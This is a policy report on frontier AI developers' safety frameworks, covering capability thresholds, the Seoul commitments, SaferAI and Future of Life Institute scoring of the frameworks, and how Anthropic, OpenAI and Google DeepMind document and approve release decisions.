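# Transparency and Documentation of Frontier AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

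## What a frontier safety framework is and what it could put on record

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of frontier AI models, the most advanced general-purpose models, sets out how it will look for severe dangers in them and what it will do if it finds any. These dangers include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and AI research that runs with little human control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The first companies to write frameworks did so voluntarily, but a California law and a European Union code of practice now call for them.

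The company makes decisions under the framework in private. To find out what it promised, who made the decisions and why, and whether it kept its promises, outsiders have to rely on the records it keeps and lets them read.

### The if-then structure

*Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, divides a framework into three areas: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance. A conditional rule connects these areas. If a model is found to have a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place before going any further.

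The company starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. It then works out what a model would have to be able to do to make that possible. That level of ability is the capability threshold. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reprints many of these thresholds in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat.

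Next, testers have to try hard to draw out everything the model can do (called elicitation), because a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is. Even after a good test, somebody has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold, because a score on a set of questions is only evidence about what a novice could achieve with the model in a real laboratory.

If it has, the company must meet its safeguard standard. The standard usually covers both security for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model on his own machines, and deployment safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or limits on who gets access. Once the safeguards are ready, the company decides whether they are sufficient and either releases the model or holds it back. Some frameworks also set requirements for an earlier stage. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness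 Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level already needs them during development.

OpenAI applied the Critical rule to a model called Astra in 2026. In August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had not yet classified the model, but it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. About three weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Doubt about the threshold was enough to trigger some of the safeguards, whereas under a framework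 that required a firm finding, the work would have continued in the meantime.

METR found in December 2025 that all twelve published frameworks included deployment safeguards, but only nine had capability thresholds as METR defines them. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. Nine frameworks stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the companies' thresholds as ad hoc and fragmented, with limited justification.

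### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first policy that September, OpenAI published a "beta" version in December, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. The publication dates come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which catalogues every public version of these documents.

Four days after Google DeepMind published its policy, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) turned what three companies were already doing into a shared promise. Sixteen companies signed at first. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists them, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI in France, Naver in South Korea and Zhipu in China. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and, in the extreme, not to develop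 or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The deadline had an effect, as seven of the twelve companies in Zhu's catalogue first published a framework in February 2025, the month of the French summit.

The signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out these commitments, but a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company should still share that information with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate".

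In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) discusses how this might work in practice. Security is the clearest case for the first exception. A company could state publicly that its data centre security meets its commitments, and give the government the exact security level and the details, which would help an attacker. The planned dates of a training run fall under the second exception, because competitors could adjust their own launches in response. Belfield thinks the public would also benefit substantially from knowing the dates, and asks for that benefit to be weighed against the competitive risk. He gives little weight to the objection that the paperwork would be a burden, since companies already hold this information to plan a training run.

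The clause does not specify who does the weighing, so in practice the company does it, and the company does not have to disclose which exception it is relying on. An outsider who finds a gap in the public documents therefore cannot tell whether the company withheld something for a good reason or a bad one, or never wrote it down.

Four more companies have since joined, for a total of twenty signatories. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six signatories had none, according to METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The remaining two fit neither group. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that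 runs on its devices.

Zhu's catalogue, which runs to July 2026, still lists twelve companies. That month, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, reported no published framework at Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish one. The twelve frameworks differ a great deal. Most concentrate on catastrophe, while Cohere's, for example, deals with malicious use and with matters such as discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

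### The documents around a framework

A framework is a standing rule, so readers must consult other documents to see how a company applied it to a particular model.

The most familiar document is the system card, which some companies call a model card. A company publishes it with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. For most releases, it is the only place outsiders can look for the test results behind a decision.

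Anthropic added a second kind of document with version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. Its Risk Reports appear every three to six months and cover the company's models together. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they should contain threat models, evidence, mitigations, an analysis of the risks, and reviews of past decisions. A system card written for launch day can hardly supply such reviews. Mowshowitz is sceptical of the policy as a whole, which he reads as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, but he regards the periodic reports as one of the few parts that come close to a commitment.

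Companies revise their frameworks, so a reader also needs to know which version was in force and what the company changed. A change log provides this information. Zhu distinguishes a full marked-up text (a redline), an itemised list and a prose announcement, and finds that some revisions come with no account of what changed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

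The law also requires some documents. Under California's SB 53, a company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that the company may include this report in a system card. Other material under the same law goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public, as De explains in *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers*.

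Companies have also begun to keep companion documents alongside their main frameworks. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic hosts a Frontier Compliance Framework on a portal. These documents make it harder for outsiders to track commitments, because a commitment that disappears from the main framework may have lapsed or may have moved to a companion document. Companies normally don't release the records closest to their decisions, such as raw test logs, internal memos and meeting minutes.

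### Four failings that look alike

An outsider may be unable to tell whether a company kept a promise because of how the promise was worded, because no record exists, or because the record is confidential. These problems are worth distinguishing because fixing one does not fix the others.

An *underspecified commitment* is a promise worded so vaguely that an outsider could not say what would count as breaking it. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once referred to models that substantially accelerate progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Zhu found that a later version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no figure. If a model sped up research by half, no outsider could show whether it had crossed the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of all twelve frameworks, lists vague commitments as one reason it is hard to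 tell whether companies have kept their word. Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative thresholds, arguing that the science of assessing these risks is young and that a fixed number may suit one model but not the next. That is a fair reason not to set a number in advance, but once a company has tested a model, it should still state what it took its threshold to mean.

A *discretionary clause* contains a word such as "may", which leaves the company free to act or not. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's judgements about whether protections suffice "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. This clause is clear, but OpenAI would not breach it by skipping the review. Better definitions would not make the review mandatory, but replacing "may" with "must" would.

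An *unrecorded decision* is one where the public record does not show that the company made it, who made it, or why. In early 2025 Meta replaced the file containing its framework with a different text under the same version number. Zhu compared the two files and found that the new one covered only models that exceed the frontier, while the old one also covered models that match it. Meta published no account of the change. Outsiders can see the difference between the files, but they cannot tell who approved it or whether Meta meant to narrow the scope.

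Last, a company may have *recorded a decision and withheld the record*. The change log of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its portal, so readers could see the company's summary of each change but could not check it against the earlier versions. Withholding is sometimes defensible, as the Seoul exceptions allow, and a withheld record, unlike one that was never made, can still go to a regulator or an outside reviewer.

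### An invented release decision

Suppose a company's framework sets a threshold at "meaningful help" to a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. The company's testers measure this with a 200-question exam on laboratory work and treat a score of 60 percent as reaching the threshold. A new model answers 114 questions correctly, or 57 percent. With 200 questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 64 percent, a range that includes the 60 percent cutoff.

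Five managers meet to discuss it. One wants to switch on the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Another replies that the threshold is 60 and the model is under it. They agree to treat the model as below the threshold, and a week later the company releases it with a system card stating that the model did not reach the threshold.

The company could have made a record at any of these points:

| Point | What a record would hold | Who could read it |
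|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The exam, the 60 percent line and the reasons for it, with a date before the test | Staff; everyone, if the company publishes it |
| Test result | 114 of 200, the margin of error, and how hard the testers worked to draw out the model's ability | Test team and managers; everyone, if it is in the system card |
| Outside test | The findings of an independent evaluator or a government agency | The evaluator and the company; everyone, if they publish |
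| Threshold judgement | The finding "below", who made it, and how they treated the margin of error | Managers and safety staff; outside reviewers with access |
| Discussion | Who attended, the proposal for a precaution, and the reply | Those present; the board, if it receives the minutes |
| Sign-off | The name of the person who approved the release, the date, the grounds and any conditions | Management and board; a regulator with a right to see it |
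| Release document | The system card and any transparency report that the law requires | Everyone |
| Later review | Whether the judgement still looks right after some months of use | The reviewers; everyone, if it is in a public risk report |

Only the release document is certain to reach the public, and in this case it contains one sentence about the decision. The outside test may leave no public record. Companies in the United States can voluntarily give the federal government access to a model up to 30 days before release, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the testing framework was confidential and that neither side had to publish results or disclose that a company took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

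The if-then structure makes this worse, because it can leave the fewest records of close cases, where the judgement is hardest. If the managers had found that the model reached the threshold, the framework would have required safeguards, and someone would have had to judge whether they were sufficient. Each of those steps would have been an occasion to write something down. A finding of "below" triggers none of them.

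The sentence in the system card is also consistent with several different accounts of what happened. The managers may have kept full minutes, which are on file at the company. They may have settled the question in an informal conversation. The framework may have allowed them to consult outside biologists without requiring it, and they chose not to. Or there may never have been a 60 percent threshold, only five people's sense of what "meaningful help" meant. A reader who has only the card cannot tell which of these happened. If the company had published the score, the number of questions and the threshold, the reader could work out the margin of error and ask who had decided to release the model despite the uncertainty.

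## What scored readings of the frameworks find missing

The invented company gave the public one sentence about its decision, but its framework would run to several pages, which anyone can grade against a list of what a framework should contain. In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric with seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but did not use it to grade any company. Some of the criteria are also broad, so two careful readers could agree that a framework should be "robust" and still disagree about which practices would make it so.

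In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six researchers from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, instead used 65 narrower criteria to score each of the twelve published frameworks.

### How SaferAI marked the frameworks

The criteria come from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Campos and colleagues had adapted practices from those industries to frontier AI, and SaferAI turned their scheme into a four-part checklist. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts and how it would notice that a model had exceeded that level. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Each part counts for a quarter of the total, and within each part the researchers gave more weight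 to the criteria they thought mattered more.

A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on a criterion. It gets 0 if it doesn't mention the matter, 10 for a bare acknowledgement, and 50 for a partly developed approach with important gaps. One criterion is whether the company describes its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every risk it covers. Meta scored 75 because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it means to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10. Its framework ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

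A framework scores lower for discretionary wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will", because a firm rule lets outsiders examine a company's plan before the danger arrives. The researchers accept that an outside audit can also hold a company to account, so on some criteria a company can earn marks for an audit instead of a firm public promise.

One researcher did the initial scoring for identification, analysis and treatment, and a second did it for governance. Two others then reviewed every score for consistency between companies. For each score, the researchers published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, more than 100,000 words in total. A reader who thinks Google DeepMind deserved 25 for its risk tolerance can look up the passage and argue for that score.

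The researchers scored only the frameworks and left out system cards and research papers, which they had included in the 2024 edition. A research paper may describe something that a company did once. Anthropic published work in 2022 on testers who searched its models for unexpected dangers, but an outsider can't tell whether the company still does this if its framework doesn't mention it. Scoring only the frameworks also means that a careful company with a short document will score too low, and a company that writes well but ignores its own framework will score too high.

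### The scores and the peer ceiling

The table gives the scores in percent.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
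| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Peer ceiling | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

The last row, the peer ceiling, shows what a company would score if it copied the best available text on every criterion. Suppose there were two companies and two criteria of equal weight. The first company scores 75 and 10, an average of 42.5. The second scores 25 and 50, an average of 37.5. The best scores on the two criteria are 75 and 50, so the peer ceiling is 62.5, which is higher than either company's average.

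A company that adopted the strongest commitments made by any of the twelve companies would score 54 percent, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. SaferAI takes this as a sign that stronger commitments are feasible, since at least one company has already made each of them.

I would discount that somewhat if all promises were equally hard to make, but they are not. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five the researchers count as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

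The researchers acknowledge that companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to act on what they publish, so they may find it easier to use ambitious wording. Taking the highest of twelve marks 65 times also selects marks where a scorer was generous, so the ceiling is somewhat too high.

The score a company could reach by copying everyone's best text varies widely across the four parts. In governance it is 75 percent, against a median of 20. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and audit departments, but most AI companies haven't written them into their frameworks. In risk analysis and evaluation it is only 39 percent, and the researchers suggest that the methods needed to score higher may not exist yet.

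SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and discloses this in a footnote. The connection matters for G42's own rank, which was third overall and second in governance, but much less for the ceiling. Leaving G42 out would lower the ceiling only from 54 to about 52, based on the study's published marks and weights.

### What the frameworks leave out

All twelve companies scored 0 on SaferAI's criterion for stating a risk tolerance. SaferAI wants each company to say what probability it will accept of a given level of harm, for example less than a 1 percent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage.

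Some developers specify a level of harm but not the probability of it they would accept. In its framework, xAI specifies more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A company that accepted a one in ten chance of such harm could publish the same definition as one that accepted a one in a million chance. The companies still accept some level of risk when they choose their safeguards, but outsiders can't see what it is or notice if it rises.

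Capability thresholds have a similar problem. Many frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift", which means that a model gives somebody significant extra help towards a harmful goal, but they don't say how much help is meaningful. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for numerical thresholds, and the other four scored 25 percent. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, is more precise. A model reaches it if a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. People could still disagree about what counts as a generation and when it began and ended, but the threshold specifies how much faster progress must be.

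No company scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable standard that its deployment safeguards must meet. Such a standard might require that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, succeed less than 1 percent of the time. OpenAI scored 75 percent for describing in words what its safeguards should achieve, including resistance to jailbreaks and detection of harmful use. From that description, an outsider can learn what to look for in a system card, but not which results would count as a failure.

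The frameworks score better on security against theft than on deployment measures. Google DeepMind scored 50 for a measurable standard because it ties its thresholds to a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. Amazon scored 74 for the security measures themselves, which it describes over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards. The highest score for deployment measures was 40. Security teams can draw on decades of work on computer security, but there is no comparable body of work on stopping the misuse of chatbots.

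The weakest safeguards are those against loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own actions rather than human misuse. Their median score was 6 percent. Google DeepMind, for instance, writes that it is researching approaches for its highest loss-of-control threshold, but does not say when it expects to have an approach.

All these criteria concern dangers that a company already knows about. SaferAI also looked for open-ended red teaming, in which testers search a model for dangers that nobody has listed. Nine companies scored 0 for having such a process before release, Amazon scored 10, and G42 and NVIDIA each scored 7. OpenAI's first framework had promised a team to identify new categories of risk as they emerged, so at least one company once thought the commitment feasible. Meta scored 63 for looking for new risks after release, partly because it holds periodic workshops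 on new threats, though it doesn't say how often.

In governance, the rules for deciding whether to release a model scored comparatively well, with ten companies at 50 percent or more. Most frameworks lack someone with the standing to challenge that decision. Only Anthropic scored above 25 percent for having a senior officer responsible for risk, and eight companies scored 0. Only G42 clearly described a risk committee of managers. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0 for internal audit.

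All twelve also scored 0 on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently. A company could therefore invite outsiders to test a model, earn marks for doing so, and then prevent them from publishing an unwelcome result, without breaking its framework.

Under the study's weights, making that last promise in full would add less than a fifth of a percentage point to a company's total. The two groups of criteria that deal specifically with transparency make up 2.5 percent of the total, although companies also earn marks for being specific under many other criteria. SaferAI chose its weights according to what it thinks makes risk management effective. For someone who wants to know whether outsiders can check a company's conduct, the marks on individual criteria are more useful than the overall score.

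### Comparison with established risk management

SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational. A score of 34 percent means that a company's framework contains about a third, weighted by importance, of what the researchers would expect from a mature, dangerous industry, not that the company is a third of the way to being safe. The researchers defend the comparison by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from such industries.

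*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier models and deal with narrow systems. It also finds that frontier companies' practices often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. Both the standards and the frameworks may therefore have to change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the two to recommend what future standards should contain.

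The benchmark is fairer on some criteria than on others. Airlines can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so a company can reasonably decline, at least for now, to put a probability on one. An internal audit requires no new science, so a company can't use the same excuse for lacking one.

Some of what SaferAI asks for is now also in the European Union's code of practice, which calls for measurable thresholds of acceptable risk, with safety margins for uncertainty. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with the code and reports that Anthropic's framework at the time set only a qualitative boundary.

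### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute uses a panel instead of a checklist. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 for 37 indicators in six domains: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

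Seven outside experts graded the evidence, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. It published the evidence and some of the panel's comments but kept the individual grades confidential, so a company can't trace its grade to a specific passage and mark, as it can with SaferAI's scores.

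No company scored higher than a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letters can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, in December 2025, was a C+. Its 2.28 in the new edition is a C in the table and a C+ in the accompanying text.

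The panel's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to halt if their models approach a danger threshold. In some cases, whether a company halts now depends on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the grades, which depend on how much the panel thinks each failing matters. It is less of a reason to doubt that the pledges changed, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

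Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework, despite promising to publish one when it signed the Seoul commitments.

### Why the raters disagree

Five companies have a published framework and appear in both exercises.

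| Company | SaferAI, overall | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The raters agree on the top two and put xAI at the bottom, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, differs even more sharply from SaferAI, giving Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

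SaferAI says the ratings differ because it looks only at the framework, while other raters also give credit for safety research and system cards. Meta's framework has more detail on how a model could lead to a catastrophe and on monitoring after release, and Google DeepMind's has more discretionary clauses.

This explanation works well for the overall grades, where the framework counts for only a sixth of the institute's total, but less well for the grades on frameworks alone. For those, the institute used SaferAI's set of indicators and drew on its evidence, and the panel still put Google DeepMind ahead. But even in this domain, the panel looked beyond the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework, yet each received a D-, partly because they have safety teams.

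Different weighting could also explain why the rankings differ. Meta scores higher than Google DeepMind in three of SaferAI's four parts but much lower in risk treatment. If risk treatment counted for 40 percent of the total and the other parts for 20 percent each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8 to 21. A panel member who cared most about safeguards could therefore accept all of SaferAI's marks and still rank Google DeepMind above Meta.

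The gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is also very small. On the criterion for publishing models of how risks arise, Meta scored 50 and Google DeepMind 25. If the researchers had given Meta 25 too, its total would have dropped by one point, erasing its lead. They acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about scores like this one. Such disagreements could change the order of the two companies, but they are too small to close the gap between 34 percent and 8 percent.

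Scores can also shift quickly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), published that July, used similar criteria and gave Meta 33 percent for risk identification and Google DeepMind 17 percent. In SaferAI's later study, Meta scored 23 percent and Google DeepMind 22 percent. Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework between the two studies, so the shifts may partly reflect changes in the text as well as in the marking.

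### Scores for frameworks that have since changed

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic replaced that version with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. SaferAI had already finished its assessment, so its score of 34 percent describes a policy no longer in force. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded the newer policy, and its report mentions that SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026.

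The new version dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. Under SaferAI's weights, this would lower Anthropic's overall score only slightly. Version 2.2 scored 50 percent on the criterion for halting development, which counts for 3.25 percent of the total. If version 3.0 scored 0 on that criterion and the same on all the others, Anthropic's overall score would fall by about 1.6 points, and OpenAI would move into first place. The panel severely criticised the change, but Anthropic's overall score in the institute's index fell only from 2.67 to 2.66.

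## Who decides and what record the decision leaves

To see how a particular decision moves through a company, a reader has to follow the procedure in force at the time, from the first test to the final approval, because a framework's score doesn't show this.

OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, but it still linked to the April 2025 version when it placed Astra at the Critical level in September. It does not appear to have published a replacement by mid-November, so version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the text to consult.

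A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and is meant to comply with California and European Union law. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasons for any material change to the Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days of the change, but it makes no such promise for the appendix.

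### The procedures at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares OpenAI's two documents with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, elects part of the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company.

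| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Staff, who report on the model's capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who advises | Other employees and, usually, trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, which may consult outside experts |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
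| Who can overrule | The board and the Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; the policy gives them no explicit veto in other cases | The board |
| What the company must write down | The evidence, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify it | The reports to the group, the group's decision and reasoning, and a justification for accepting the risk |
| Who receives it | The board and the Trust get the decision, the full report and the internal feedback; at least 200 employees get the full report; the public gets a redacted one | Leadership gets the group's advice; a board committee can demand reports; employees can ask for a summary; the public gets test results and reasons for major deployments |

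Anthropic applies most of this procedure to its periodic Risk Reports, not to each release. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions on development and deployment, but the policy doesn't require a separate written statement of the reasons. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, and it decides for itself whether the difference is significant.

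The policy is stricter about models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company starts using such a model between two Risk Reports, and the model falls within their scope, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Few other clauses in these documents require a company to reassess its own decisions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps make the decision, interprets the policy and receives complaints that someone has broken it, roles that could conflict. To limit the conflict, Anthropic gives staff another executive to complain to and sends complaints about the officer to at least one board member. If the company confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public.

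At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designated deputy appoints its members to one-year terms, appoints its chair, and makes the final decision. The framework also explicitly allows leadership to decide without the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This clause isn't limited to emergencies. It makes sense in an emergency, when a committee that could block a decision by failing to meet would be dangerous, but the framework already has a fast-track procedure for those cases.

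OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a fuller record of the advice leadership receives than of the decision leadership makes. OpenAI must document what the advisory group decides and why. If leadership follows the advice, the group's reasons can also serve as the record of leadership's decision. If leadership rejects the advice or never asks for it, the framework doesn't require a written response. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it could do so without mentioning that the group had advised against one.

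The legal document fills part of this gap by requiring OpenAI to explain in writing why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions come close to a record of what would have led to the opposite decision. The document doesn't specify who signs the justification, though, or commit OpenAI to publishing all of it.

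OpenAI's board has explicit power to reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the committee as an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. Anthropic's directors have no such explicit power over an ordinary Risk Report, so they could not stop a bad decision as easily. But they automatically receive each approved report together with the internal criticism of it, which makes them more likely than OpenAI's directors to learn that someone objected.

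Neither company ties the assessment to a named team. This mattered when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team remains. Whichever account is right, OpenAI's framework requires reports on a model but doesn't specify which team must write them, so OpenAI could reorganise the work without violating the framework.

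### Google as the weaker case

SaferAI scored Google DeepMind even lower than xAI for governance. Google has since added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in version 3.1 (April 2026). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

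Commentary on the rest of the update is more favorable. Google added "tracked" capability levels below its critical ones, so it has to pay attention to a model earlier. It also introduced a higher security standard, level 2+, which applies to three types of dangerous capability, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). On this evidence, Google has become more exact about when protections begin than about who makes the decisions. Outside involvement is also discretionary, since Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate".

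About 90 specialists who assess the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear risks, were due to move in September 2026 from DeepMind to the unit that handles public policy and government relations, according to a Russian-language report by Darth Sahara (2026), *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. The move could give them some independence from the engineers whose models they test, but it could also put them under managers whose job is to defend the company to governments. If Google's framework named the assessment team and the executive it reports to, the company would have to revise the framework to make such a move, and outsiders would see the revision.

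### A halt that depends on having a lead

A procedure can specify who decides even when the rule they apply doesn't determine the answer. Anthropic's promise to delay development, for example, applies when the company has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one too. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and will delay development and deployment as needed to meet that requirement. The duty ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

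A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup.

Anthropic gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Outsiders can't measure all of this themselves, but they can read Anthropic's conclusion, because each Risk Report must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the threshold.

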